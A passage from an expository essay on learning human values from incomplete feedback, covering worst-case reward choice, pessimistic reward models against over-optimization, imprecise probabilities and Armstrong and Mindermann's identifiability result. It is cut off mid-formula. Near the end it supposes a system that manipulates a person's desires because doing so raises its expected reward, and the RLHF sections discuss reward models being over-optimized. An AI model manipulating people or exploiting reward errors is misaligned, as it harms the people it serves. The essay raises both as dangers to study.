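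The rule is more useful in the invented case of the driver whose toll choices put the value of a minute between 20 and 50 cents. An estimate of 35 cents can be wrong by at most 15 cents, while an estimate of 22 cents can be wrong by as much as 28, so 35 is safer even though the choices don't make it more likely to be correct.

### From feedback to a decision

Lazzati and Metelli turn this reasoning into a general framework. The feedback determines a feasible set R. The intended use determines a loss L(r, x), which is what the system loses by choosing x if r is the true reward. The robust choice is the x that minimizes

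max over r in R of L(r, x).

The meaning of x depends on the use. If the system has to plan in a new environment, x is a policy and the loss is how far that policy falls short of the best one there. If the system has to estimate how strongly someone prefers one trajectory to another, x is a number and the loss is the error. If the designer doesn't yet know what the reward will be used for, x can be a reward function.

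Most existing methods pick one reward from the feasible set, often whichever one the optimizer happens to reach, and treat it as true. Lazzati and Metelli object that this choice is unjustified and comes with no estimate of the possible loss.

Their framework also refines the test that Skalse and colleagues proposed, under which feedback is adequate only if every feasible reward recommends the same thing. Suppose two rewards fit the feedback. Under the first, three actions are worth 1, 0 and 0, and under the second they are worth 0.9, 1 and 0. The best action differs, so the feedback fails the test. Yet a system that takes the first action loses at most 0.1. Taking the first action 91 percent of the time and the second otherwise lowers the worst expected loss slightly further, to 0.09. (Lazzati and Metelli suggest an equal mixture for a case like this, but that would lose 0.5 under the first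 reward.)

The smallest worst-case loss that any choice can achieve measures how little the feedback helps with a particular use. Lazzati and Metelli call it the feedback's uninformativeness for that use. The driver's toll choices have an uninformativeness of 15 cents for estimating the value of a minute. For deciding whether to pay one dollar to save ten minutes, their uninformativeness is zero, because ten minutes are worth at least two dollars under every feasible reward.

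### A robust reward that the data rule out

When the output is a reward function, the robust choice is the Chebyshev centre of the feasible set, which is the point with the smallest distance to the set's farthest member. This point can lie outside the set.

One of Lazzati and Metelli's examples, retold with food, shows how. A host's program has to choose a dish for a guest. The data allow two reward functions. In one, fish is worth 1 and meat 0, and in the other the values are reversed. The vegetarian dish is worth 0.5 in both. Serving fish or meat could lose 1, while serving the vegetarian dish loses 0.5 either way. If the program has to pass a reward function to a separate planner, it should pass one that ranks the vegetarian dish first. Neither of the two reward functions does so, and no mixture of them does either, because in any mixture fish or meat is worth at least 0.5.

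Whether the centre of a set of rewards lies in the set depends on the distance used as the loss. Take the rewards (1, 1, 1), (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1), and all their mixtures. If distance means the largest difference in any component, the centre is (0, 0, 0), which is outside the set because the components of every member add up to at least 1. With ordinary straight-line distance, the centre of a closed convex set always lies in the set.

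A robust reward, like the polarized belief that maximizes the worst-case squared error, is therefore chosen for a particular task. Someone who later took the host's reward function as a description of the guest's preferences would wrongly conclude that the guest prefers vegetarian food.

The robust choice's advantage over an arbitrary feasible reward also varies. When the loss behaves like a distance, the robust choice can at best halve the worst-case error. In planning, the advantage can be much larger. If the only feedback is that a demonstrated policy is optimal, a system that picks the all-zero reward may follow any policy, including one that earns nothing. The robust choice is to follow the demonstrated policy, which loses nothing under any feasible reward.

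### Six pieces of feedback about Alice

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much a person prefers one policy to another. It accepts demonstrations that are close to optimal, comparisons of trajectories and comparisons of whole policies. Each piece of feedback restricts the set of feasible rewards but keeps it convex, so the algorithm can search efficiently for the smallest and largest preferences, m and M, that the feedback allows. It returns the midpoint, (m + M)/2, as its estimate, along with the worst-case error, (M − m)/2.

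Their experiment uses a simulated three-lane road where a car may meet a ball, a square or a triangle. A simulated person, Alice, values these at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The task is to estimate how much more Alice values a policy of always steering right than one of always steering left, over five steps. The true answer is 0.39. Instead of Alice's reward, the algorithm receives six randomly generated pieces of feedback that agree with it.

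| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Smallest preference the feedback allows | −0.62 |
| Largest preference the feedback allows | 1.02 |
| Estimate returned by Rob-ReL | 0.20 |
| Worst-case error of that estimate | 0.82 |
| Worst-case error of an arbitrary feasible reward | 1.64 |
| True preference | 0.39 |

The interval is too wide to establish which policy Alice prefers. The estimate was off by only 0.19, but this was a single illustration with error-free feedback and exact knowledge of the environment, so it is weak evidence of typical accuracy. The 0.82 is more useful because it gives a designer reason not to rely on the estimate.

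An interval this wide can still support a decision. If a system had to choose one of the two policies for Alice, it could lose at most 0.62 by steering right and as much as 1.02 by steering left. Minimizing the worst-case loss would then select steering right, which is the policy Alice prefers.

A designer who finds 0.82 too high can collect more feedback or make a stronger assumption, such as that a demonstrator behaves optimally rather than nearly optimally. The stronger assumption shrinks the feasible set and lowers the calculated error without any new evidence. But if it is false, the true reward may lie outside the set, and the real error can exceed the calculated one. Lazzati and Metelli accept this tradeoff as long as the assumption seems realistic enough.

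### Robust imitation and regret

Worst-case reasoning about rewards is older than this framework. In 2007, Umar Syed and Robert Schapire treated imitation as a game. One player picks a policy π, and the other picks a reward r from those that put non-negative weights on features known to be desirable. The learner looks for the policy with the largest guaranteed advantage over the demonstrator's policy π_E:

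max over π of min over r of [J(π, r) − J(π_E, r)].

Copying the demonstrator guarantees an advantage of zero, so the solution is at least as good as the demonstrator under every allowed reward and may be better. Unlike a learner that only matches average features, a learner that plays this game would abandon a wasteful driver's route for one that is quicker and uses less fuel, because that route is better under any weighting of time and fuel. It would not switch to a route that is quicker but burns more fuel, because the driver might care only about fuel. In 2018, Jessie Huang and colleagues extended robust planning to the rewards consistent with demonstrations from several experts. Their agent imitated the experts in familiar states and avoided states that might be harmful.

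Another line of work used the worst case to decide what to ask a person. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012, first presented in 2009), Regan and Boutilier chose policies by their worst-case regret over the feasible rewards. Their system starts with an upper and a lower bound on each reward and asks yes-or-no questions of the form "Is this reward at least b?", where b is halfway between the bounds.

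The example of the driver's tolls shows how an answer lowers regret. Suppose an assistant must decide whether to pay three dollars to save ten minutes. If a minute is worth only 20 cents, paying wastes one dollar, and if a minute is worth 50 cents, refusing forgoes two dollars. Paying therefore has the lower worst-case regret, at one dollar. The assistant then asks whether a minute is worth at least 35 cents. If the driver says yes, the regret falls to zero, because paying is right wherever the value lies from 35 to 50 cents. If the driver says no, refusing becomes the safer choice, with a worst-case regret of 50 cents.

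Regan and Boutilier's best strategy asks about a reward only if its bounds are far apart and either the current policy or its strongest rival often collects it. They tested the strategy on 20 random problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. On average, worst-case regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions, and the policy was close to optimal after fewer than 50. At the end, the total width of the bounds was still 68 percent of what it was at the start. Always asking about the reward with the widest bounds reduced the total width to 16 percent but lowered regret more slowly.

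In a larger test, the system had to divide computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of situation and action. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only about 12 percent of the combinations. These results assume that the person answers every question correctly. Regan and Boutilier leave mistaken answers to later work, and a single wrong answer could permanently exclude the true reward.

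### What an entropy bonus protects against

Entropy bonuses in policy training are also connected to worst-case rewards. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, argue that maximizing reward plus entropy is equivalent to playing against an adversary who chooses the reward. They compare a policy trained with a bonus to a good rock-paper-scissors player, who varies their moves because an opponent can easily beat someone who always plays rock.

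Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, describe the set of rewards from which this adversary can choose. For a single decision, with r as the reward used in training and r̃ as the true reward, the set contains every r̃ for which

log Σₐ exp(r(a) − r̃(a)) ≤ ε.

No action can then be worth less than its training reward by more than ε. Lowering several actions at once uses up the allowance faster. For a policy π, the worst reward in the set is r̃(a) = r(a) − log π(a) − ε, which is least generous to the actions that the policy takes most often. Averaging it over the policy's actions gives

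worst-case reward = expected training reward + entropy of π − ε.

Because ε is constant, the policy that maximizes reward plus entropy has the best worst case. This result is a counterpart of the theorem that links maximum entropy to worst-case log loss.

In one of their examples, two actions have training rewards of 2 and 1. The best policy with an entropy bonus takes the first action 73 percent of the time. If ε is log 2, or 0.69, which is just large enough for the set to include the training reward, this policy earns at least 1.62 on average. A policy that always takes the first action could earn as little as 1.31. But if the training reward is correct, the random policy earns 1.73 on average, while always taking the first action earns 2.

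The guarantee fails for larger errors. If the first action is really worth 0 and the second is worth 1, the true reward lies outside the set and the random policy earns only 0.27. A larger ε would allow for such errors, but it would also lower the guaranteed reward without changing the policy. When the task has many steps, the limit applies to the average along the policy's path, so the adversary can concentrate its changes in situations the policy often reaches.

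Eysenbach and Levine tested the result on four simulated control tasks. Policies trained with and without the bonus both did well on the original reward, but only those trained with it did well on the worst reward in the set. This confirms the mathematics but does not establish that designers' actual mistakes fall inside the set. The set's shape comes from the entropy formula, not from anything a person has said or done. A reward model that greatly overrates a few strange answers would fall outside the set, which may help explain why entropy bonuses did not prevent over-optimization in Çağatan and Akgün's experiments.

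### Pessimistic reward models

For language models, nobody can compute the full set of rewards that fit people's comparisons of answers. Researchers instead try to build reward models that give low scores where there is little data.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to searching for the worst feasible reward. It continues training an ordinary reward model with two aims. The model should still predict people's comparisons, and it should give the answers it currently scores highest the lowest possible scores relative to a reference model's answers. This should remove high scores that the comparisons do not support.

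They trained a model with 1 billion parameters to summarize posts and had a larger model judge its summaries against human ones. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained model won, with and without the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model.

| Reward model | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2 | 7.2 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0 | 40.8 |

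Without the penalty, the ordinary reward model led to disastrous over-optimization, and the pessimistic one prevented it. But pessimism raised the best result by only 0.6 points, so on this task it mainly replaced the penalty. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, the pessimistic method reached 98.3 percent, against 91.8 percent for ordinary training with the penalty.

Another approach takes less compute because it leaves the reward model unchanged and corrects its scores afterwards. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers and the one that a reward model scores highest is kept. As N grows, so does the chance that one of the answers scores well because of a mistake in the reward model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. They lowered an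 answer's score when the network predicted its features badly, because such an answer is probably unusual.

On grade-school mathematics problems, selection by the reward model alone peaked at 79.3 percent correct and fell to 71.5 percent with 512 candidates. With the correction, accuracy at 512 candidates was 81.1 percent. On harder reasoning problems unlike those used to train the network, accuracy fell to 1.7 percent with the reward model alone and reached 11.0 percent with the correction. Pessimism can limit the damage from a bad reward model, but in this case ignoring the model and choosing the most typical answer was more accurate, at 22.1 percent.

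Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, take the worst case across several language models. They divide the comparisons into separate parts and train a model on each. After an adjustment that puts the models on a common scale, they favour each answer in proportion to the lowest probability any model gives it. An answer to which only one model gives a high probability therefore becomes unlikely. Their sampling procedure proposes answers and rejects many, and it takes longer when the models disagree, so a longer delay is a sign of uncertainty. They report improvements over the standard method, direct preference optimization, for models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

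### Too much caution

Critics of worst-case rules object that they let the least plausible possibility determine the choice. Suppose the driver might have paid the first toll by mistake, so a minute could be worth nothing. Paying three dollars to save ten minutes could waste all three dollars, while refusing would still forgo at most two. A worst-case rule would therefore switch from paying to refusing, however unlikely the mistake is.

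Regan and Boutilier consider maximizing the worst-case reward conservative and propose using regret instead. Under some feasible rewards, every policy does badly, and these cases can dominate a comparison of worst-case rewards. Regret leaves out such unavoidable losses. In their tests, choosing policies and questions by regret led to better policies with fewer questions than choosing them by worst-case reward. But regret doesn't help with the mistaken toll, because that calculation already uses it.

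A softer worst case addresses that problem more directly. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a distribution over the reward r of an answer and score the answer as

−β log E[exp(−r/β)].

This is the lowest score that an adversary can produce by changing the distribution if β is added to the score for each unit of relative entropy between the new distribution and the old one. The score approaches the mean reward as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks to zero. If eight of ten reward models give an answer 1 and two give it 0, the mean is 0.8 and the minimum is 0. The formula gives 0.70 when β is 1 and 0.16 when β is 0.1.

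Hahami and colleagues use the formula to explain an earlier finding that the minimum can do worse than the mean when the reward models are few or similar. The minimum uses only the lowest score, so it is the same whether one model in ten gives that score or nine do. The softer formula also takes account of how many models give low scores, but it needs a distribution over rewards, which the strict worst-case rule was supposed to avoid.

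Pessimism also guards against only one kind of error. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) distinguish bad answers that look good by chance from good answers that look bad by chance. Under the standard model of noisy choice, if two answers differ in reward by 1, the worse one wins 27 percent of the time. A good answer that appears in only one comparison can therefore easily lose it, and a pessimistic system will then avoid that answer. Rashidinejad and Tian counter the first error with robust rewards and a weighted form of entropy, and the second by adjusting the comparison labels during training so that untrustworthy ones have less influence. The combination beat direct preference optimization by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a model judges answers to instructions, but that figure does not show how much the robust rewards contributed.

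### Finding the worst case

The worst case can also be hard to compute. The number of samples and steps Rob-ReL needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but it handles a narrow class of tasks, and Lazzati and Metelli doubt that any single simple algorithm could handle all tasks. Regan and Boutilier's exact method uses a yes-or-no variable for every combination of situation and action, and they found it feasible only for small problems. They measured running times but did not prove that the problem is hard, so a faster exact method may exist.

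Their approximation was much faster, with an average error well under 10 percent, but it gives only a lower bound on the worst-case regret. The true regret can be higher than the calculated figure, so a system that relies on the approximation may stop asking questions too soon. Methods that take the minimum over several reward models have a similar weakness. Five models trained on similar data may all overrate the same answer, so even their lowest score is too high.

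### Bounds that the designer chooses

Worst-case rules usually need limits on how large a reward can be, and the data may not supply them. If the driver had paid the two-dollar toll but never refused one, the data would show that a minute is worth at least 20 cents but would set no upper limit. From the same behaviour, a designer who assumes a maximum of one dollar would get a robust estimate of 60 cents, and one who assumes ten dollars would get $5.10.

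Xu and colleagues' guarantee is also sensitive to such a limit. They assume that every reward lies between −R and R, and their bound on the policy's shortfall contains the factor (1 + exp(R))². Raising R from 1 to 5 makes this factor about 1,600 times larger. The bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons, so returning it to its original size would take about 2.6 million times as many comparisons, even if nothing else in the bound changed.

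Defenders can reply that some limit is unavoidable, because rewards have no natural unit. If the feedback consists only of rankings, doubling every reward leaves the rankings unchanged. Lazzati and Metelli restrict each reward to between 0 and 1. If the upper limit were 2 instead, both ends of the interval of preference strengths consistent with the rankings would double, and so would the worst-case error, but the same policy would have the lower worst-case regret. The choice of range therefore matters for estimating how strongly someone prefers something, and much less for choosing between policies.

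This reply does not cover limits that differ from one reward to another. If a designer allows privacy to matter twice as much as convenience, the worst case for privacy becomes twice as bad, and the system will protect it more. Such a limit is a judgement about the person, but it is easier to check than a full probability distribution, since the driver can say whether a minute could ever be worth ten dollars.

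## Keeping several beliefs, or using knowledge about people

Given incomplete data, maximizing entropy produces one distribution, and the worst-case rules produce one choice. Some critics think it is a mistake to look for a single neutral belief, and would keep every distribution that fits the data. Others would start with knowledge about people, because a system that starts out neutral may learn nothing about human values however much behaviour it observes.

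### The constraint set as a belief

The statistician Peter Walley, in a 1991 book, and the philosopher James Joyce both hold that sparse evidence calls for an indefinite belief. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) quotes Joyce's principle that "our beliefs should not be any more definitive or unambiguous than the evidence" for them. In the privacy example, the belief is the set of all distributions (t, 0.6 − 2t, 0.4 + t), with t between 0 and 0.3. A statement's lower probability is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and its upper probability is the largest.

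| Statement | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| The concern is weak | 0 | 0.3 |
| The concern is moderate | 0 | 0.6 |
| The concern is strong | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| The concern is not strong | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The interval is widest for moderate concern, the question the evidence bears on least. The intervals only summarize the belief. The distribution (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) lies inside all of them, but its average is 1.1, so it is not in the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member holds one distribution.

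One argument for keeping a set of distributions is that it distinguishes a well-supported probability from a default. Suppose one assistant has surveyed 1,000 similar people and found 292 with moderate concern, while another knows only the average of 1.4 and maximizes entropy. Both give moderate concern a probability of 0.292, although only the first has evidence for that number. Defenders of single distributions correctly reply that new evidence will move the second assistant's estimate more than the first's, but this later difference gives neither assistant a reason to act more cautiously now.

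Keeping a set of beliefs also avoids assuming independence. In the earlier example, the data are consistent with any probability from 0.6 to 0.8 that the person cares about both privacy and punctuality, while maximum entropy gives the single value 0.64.

### Evidence that widens the belief, or never moves it

Suppose the assistant notices whether the person's phone uses a dark colour scheme. The assistant doesn't know how common dark mode is or how it relates to privacy, so its set contains every joint distribution with an average concern of 1.4. In some of these, dark-mode users have an average concern of 0, and in others 2. Before looking at the phone, the assistant expects a concern of exactly 1.4. After seeing either dark or light mode, its estimate is anywhere from 0 to 2.

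Statisticians call this dilation, and it seems perverse that the assistant's belief becomes vaguer whatever it learns. The best reply is that every member of the committee updates correctly by Bayes' rule, but they disagree about what dark mode indicates. Members who raise their estimate on seeing dark mode would have lowered it on seeing light mode, so the two resulting sets of beliefs differ even though their intervals match. The assistant could ignore the colour scheme if it knew that it was unrelated to privacy, but it does not know that.

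Dilation also depends on how the system updates. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) emphasizes that one updating rule can produce dilation where another does not, even with the same set of probabilities. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, show that similar losses of opinion arise in a much broader class of theories than those that use sets of probabilities. These replies make dilation less strange, but the assistant still can't give a useful estimate after a glance at a phone. A designer who knows that colour schemes have little to do with privacy can remove the distributions that cause dilation, but that means adding knowledge about people.

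The opposite problem is belief inertia. Suppose the assistant makes ten independent observations, each three times as likely if the person's concern is moderate as if it is not. The maximum-entropy belief then gives moderate concern a probability above 99.99 percent. The set's upper probability also approaches 1, but its lower probability stays at 0, because one member of the set gives moderate concern a prior probability of 0, which Bayes' rule cannot raise.

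Walley accepts that someone who starts with a completely vacuous belief learns nothing from evidence, and recommends starting with one that is only close to vacuous. If every member of the set must initially give moderate concern a probability of at least 1 percent, the lower probability rises to 99.8 percent after the ten observations. This works well, but the designer has to choose the 1 percent. Another proposal is to drop members that predicted the evidence very badly, which requires a cutoff.

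### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that no acceptable rule connects imprecise beliefs to choices. Suppose an agent's probability for rain tomorrow is the interval from 10 to 80 percent. The agent cares only about money and knows that someone will offer it two bets in quick succession.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
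| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

Bet A has a positive expected value if the probability of rain is below 60 percent, and Bet B if it is above 40 percent, so any single probability favours at least one bet. But an agent with the wide interval may regard each bet as optional and refuse both. The agent loses no money to a bookmaker, but misses the certain $5 it would have gained by taking both bets.

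A stricter rule can prevent this. The agent could treat the midpoint, 45 percent, as the probability of rain, but Elga objects that there is then little point in having an interval. The agent could also resolve to take Bet B after refusing Bet A. Elga replies that Bet B has the same consequences whether or not anyone offered Bet A first, so refusing Bet A can't make it irrational to refuse Bet B.

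However, the argument does not work against the worst-case rule if the agent looks ahead. After accepting Bet A, the agent will also accept Bet B, because refusing it would leave an expected loss of $5 if the probability of rain is 80 percent. After refusing Bet A, the agent will also refuse Bet B, because Bet B alone could have an expected loss of $7.50. The agent foresees this and accepts both bets, since accepting both guarantees $5 and refusing both yields nothing. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes the point, which Sahlin and Weirich had also made.

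Other critics dispute the premise that refusing both bets is irrational. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, points out that Elga gives no independent argument for this premise and that a slightly weaker principle is compatible with at least one well-known rule for imprecise beliefs. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also find Elga's assumptions too strong.

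The worst-case rule has a drawback that seems more serious for value learning. Elga notes that it sometimes requires an agent to accept a loss to avoid relevant information. Suppose that sharing a calendar without asking has a loss equal to the person's concern for privacy, while asking has a loss of 1.6. Before looking at the phone's colour scheme, the assistant expects a loss of 1.4 from sharing, so it shares. After looking, its worst-case loss from sharing would be 2, so it would ask and lose 1.6. By its own standard, the assistant should accept an extra loss of up to 0.2 to avoid looking. An agent that maximizes expected value under a single distribution never expects to lose by looking at free evidence.

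### When the members disagree about what to do

Jon Williamson, who defends maximum entropy, objects that imprecise beliefs lead to paralysis. In the calendar example, the menu's expected loss ranges from 0 to 0.6, while asking an open question has a loss of 0.4. The menu has the lower expected loss under some members of the set and the higher under others, so the belief alone does not rank the two options.

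The usual reply is that a belief should leave options unranked when the evidence is not enough to rank them. Being undecided in this way differs from being indifferent. If the assistant were indifferent, lowering the loss from asking to 0.39 would make it prefer to ask, but the beliefs in the set would still disagree. The reply describes what the assistant knows well, but it is less helpful for deciding what to do, because the assistant has to choose something and leaving the calendar alone is also a choice.

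A computer that keeps a set of distributions therefore needs a rule for acting on it, such as minimizing worst-case expected loss. With such a rule, it can still act. The agents in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) plan by comparing the lowest expected values of their options, using beliefs closely related to sets of distributions. No special rule is necessary when every distribution in the set favours the same option. For example, if asking had a loss of 0.7, they would all favour the menu.

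### Using one distribution for some questions

*Safe Probability* (Grünwald, 2016) proposes a middle course, in which the system keeps a set of distributions as its real belief but uses a single "pragmatic" distribution for questions where it is reliable. This develops Grünwald's earlier view that the maximum-entropy distribution is wrong yet useful. In a basic version, the pragmatic distribution is safe for a quantity if every distribution in the set gives that quantity the same expected value as the pragmatic one does.

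In the privacy example, this is easy to check. The expected value of a quantity g(X) is

t·g(0) + (0.6 − 2t)·g(1) + (0.4 + t)·g(2).

It is the same for every t only if g(0) − 2g(1) + g(2) = 0, which means g changes by the same amount with each step up in concern. The table shows this test applied to the maximum-entropy belief.

| Question | Maximum-entropy answer | Answers the data allow | Safe? |
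|---|---|---|---|
| Average concern | 1.4 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Expected absolute error from reporting 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Expected log loss of this belief | 0.975 | 0.975 | Yes |
| Expected squared error from reporting 1.4 | 0.55 | 0.24 to 0.84 | No |
| Chance that the concern is moderate | 0.29 | 0 to 0.6 | No |
| Chance that the concern is strong | 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.7 | No |

The assistant can still report 1.4 under squared error, but it can't rely on 0.55 as a measure of how inaccurate that report will be. In the calendar case, the choice between the menu and the question depends on the chance of moderate concern, so the assistant should go back to the full set.

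Safe probability also offers a way around dilation. The assistant can ignore the phone's colour scheme and keep using 1.4. Its predicted losses will then be correct on average if the loss is linear in concern and doesn't depend on the colour scheme. The guarantee would fail if, for instance, the assistant sent dark-mode users' messages to a wider audience. It also holds only for users as a whole. Dark-mode users might have an average concern of 0.5, and the assistant would then consistently overprotect them even though its overall average was correct.

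Grünwald acknowledges that a safe forecast is not necessarily a good one. In the Netherlands, a forecaster who announces a 50 percent chance of rain every day will be roughly right about how often it rains, but those forecasts don't help anyone plan a picnic. In the privacy example, every member of the set is safe for the average, so safety alone does not favour maximum entropy.

Grünwald would like every statistical analysis to state which inferences are safe, but thinks the current theory is too complicated for that. Such a statement would still help in simple cases. For example, an assistant that passes its maximum-entropy belief to another program could attach a warning not to use it to estimate the chance of moderate concern.

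### Separating values from biases

All these methods take the average concern of 1.4 as given, but nobody observes concern directly, so a system has to infer it from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to do this.

They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Even a system with unlimited observations learns only the person's policy π, so every pair for which p(R) = π fits the data. Any reward function can be part of such a pair, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward is.

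In a constructed example, a person encrypts medical messages but clicks "accept all" on cookie banners, where it is the larger button. Five explanations fit this behaviour. The table gives the reward for each act relative to its alternative.

| How the person chooses | Reward for encrypting | Reward for accepting cookies |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the better option, but always clicks large buttons | +1 | −1 |
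| Does these things whatever their value | 0 | 0 |
| Always takes the better option | +1 | +1 |
| Always takes the worse option | −1 | −1 |
| Takes the worse option, but always clicks large buttons | −1 | +1 |

Most people would find the first explanation the most plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann call explanations like the next three degenerate. The last explanation reverses both the values and the planning of the first. If each planner fills in the rest of the person's policy in the same way, all five explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation. Observing the person in a new environment therefore can't distinguish them, though it can resolve some other ambiguities. Asking the person doesn't help either, because answering a question is also behaviour.

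Worst-case reasoning is little help in choosing a policy when every reward function remains possible. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result showing that, for any policy the system follows, there is some reward function under which the policy's regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation has to contain enough information to generate the person's policy. The degenerate explanations contain almost nothing else, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be.

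A sensible explanation is probably longer because it has to specify the person's biases in detail. In experiments on anchoring, for example, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support this claim with examples but do not prove it. If it is true, a standard simplicity prior will favour the shorter explanations. Each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so 30 extra bits make it about a billion times less probable. Observations can't reverse this, because all the explanations predict the same behaviour.

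Another part of the argument holds however complicated human biases are. Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. These results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

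The same reversal makes a neutral belief uninformative. Suppose the system spreads its belief evenly over all pairs that fit the behaviour. For every pair that gives an act a reward of +1, there is an equally probable pair that gives it −1. The average reward of every act is therefore zero, so a system that maximizes expected reward has no reason to prefer one act to another.

### The assumptions a system needs

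People still judge one another's values every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. One example is that people sometimes click a large button by mistake. A system that accepts this assumption can interpret the cookie click differently from the encryption.

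Looking inside the decision process might also help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand, her opponent Bob is playing with great confidence, and she calls. She may want money and expect her cards to win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her call fits both motives, but the steps of her reasoning would show which one she has. For a human brain, someone would still have to decide what each step means.

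Boltzmann rationality is already an assumption about how people choose, but it treats systematic biases as random errors. Psychology offers more realistic assumptions. Owain Evans and colleagues built biases such as short-sighted planning into their model of a person, and inferred them together with the person's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann see a middle ground between assuming noisy rationality and assuming only simplicity. They hope that a few modest assumptions will let a system learn the rest from data.

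Good assumptions may also have to give some possibilities very low probability. Suppose a system could manipulate a person into wanting something easy to provide. It expects a reward of 0.900 if it doesn't manipulate the person. If it does, the reward is 0.897 by the person's original values, but 1 if the manipulated desires count as genuine. If the system gives a 5 percent probability to the manipulated desires being genuine, it expects about 0.902 from manipulation, so it manipulates the person. Armstrong and Mindermann warn of this danger, and spreading probability widely makes the danger worse.

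### New situations, and who chooses the facts

In an online debate about AI alignment, one participant made the related argument that values carry over to new situations in a far more orderly way than a maximum-entropy prior predicts, because a few simple factors explain most things. A maximum-entropy prior over the possible ways of generalizing, constrained only to match past behaviour, predicts random-looking behaviour in new situations. The participant argued that someone who used such a prior without knowing about humans would have confidently predicted that humans would not want to survive, since most possible utility functions are inconsistent with human survival.

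In the privacy example, suppose the assistant knows that a person is strongly concerned about ten kinds of message but has no data on an eleventh. Maximum entropy treats the eleventh as unrelated to the others and gives each of the three levels of concern a probability of one third, and it would do the same even with evidence about a thousand other kinds.

The other side in the debate agreed that maximum entropy should not provide the final belief but thought it a good starting point. Known facts about people can be added as further constraints. Suppose a survey finds that people's concern about their location matches their concern about their messages 80 percent of the time. An assistant that knows only the average of 1.4 for messages gives strong concern about location a probability of 33 percent. Adding the survey result raises that to 49 percent. Maximum entropy then fills in whatever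 the facts leave open, which is a more modest role than producing a neutral belief from nothing.

This reply works well for correlations, which researchers can measure once they agree on how to measure concern. It doesn't solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified. A survey can establish that 70 percent of people click "accept all", but not whether the click is a mistake, because further data on behaviour would fit either answer.

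Someone therefore has to choose the assumptions that separate mistakes from preferences, and people disagree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. Letting each person decide seems fairer than leaving it to designers, but people have blind spots about their own biases, and even the order of questions can change what they report about their values. Someone also has to set the fixed limits in Millidge's proposal. An assistant will refuse cookies on the person's behalf if it treats the cookie click as a mistake, and accept them if it treats the click as a preference. If the designer has made that choice, the person should at least be able to see it and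 object.

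## Spread evenly over what?

However many facts about people a designer adds as constraints, maximum entropy still spreads probability over the remaining possibilities, and the result depends on how those possibilities are listed. Grünwald illustrates this with two observers who have no data. Mr. X distinguishes three outcomes and gives each a probability of one third. Mrs. Y cannot tell the second outcome from the third, so she lists only two and gives the first a probability of one half.

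Cases like this are called Bertrand's paradox, after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, ask how likely an unknown object is to be colourful. If "colourful" is the only term in the language, maximum entropy gives one half. If the language has separate terms for red, blue and green, and "colourful" means having at least one of these colours, it gives 7/8, because only one of the eight combinations contains no colour. Adding data may not remove the problem. If we know that half of all birds fly, maximum entropy gives an unknown thing a probability of one half of being a bird when the basic terms are "bird" and "flies", and two thirds when they are "bird" and "flying bird".

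Quantities on a continuous scale have the same problem. The driver whose toll choices put the value of a minute between 20 and 50 cents also values a dollar at between two and five minutes. Spreading belief evenly over cents per minute gives a minute an average value of 35 cents, while spreading it evenly over minutes per dollar gives an average of 30.5 cents. An assistant deciding whether to pay $3.20 to save the driver ten minutes would pay under the first belief and refuse under the second.

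### The reference measure

Entropy therefore needs a reference measure, the baseline distribution that counts as "no information". Relative to a reference measure M, the entropy of a distribution P is

Σ P(x) log(M(x) / P(x)),

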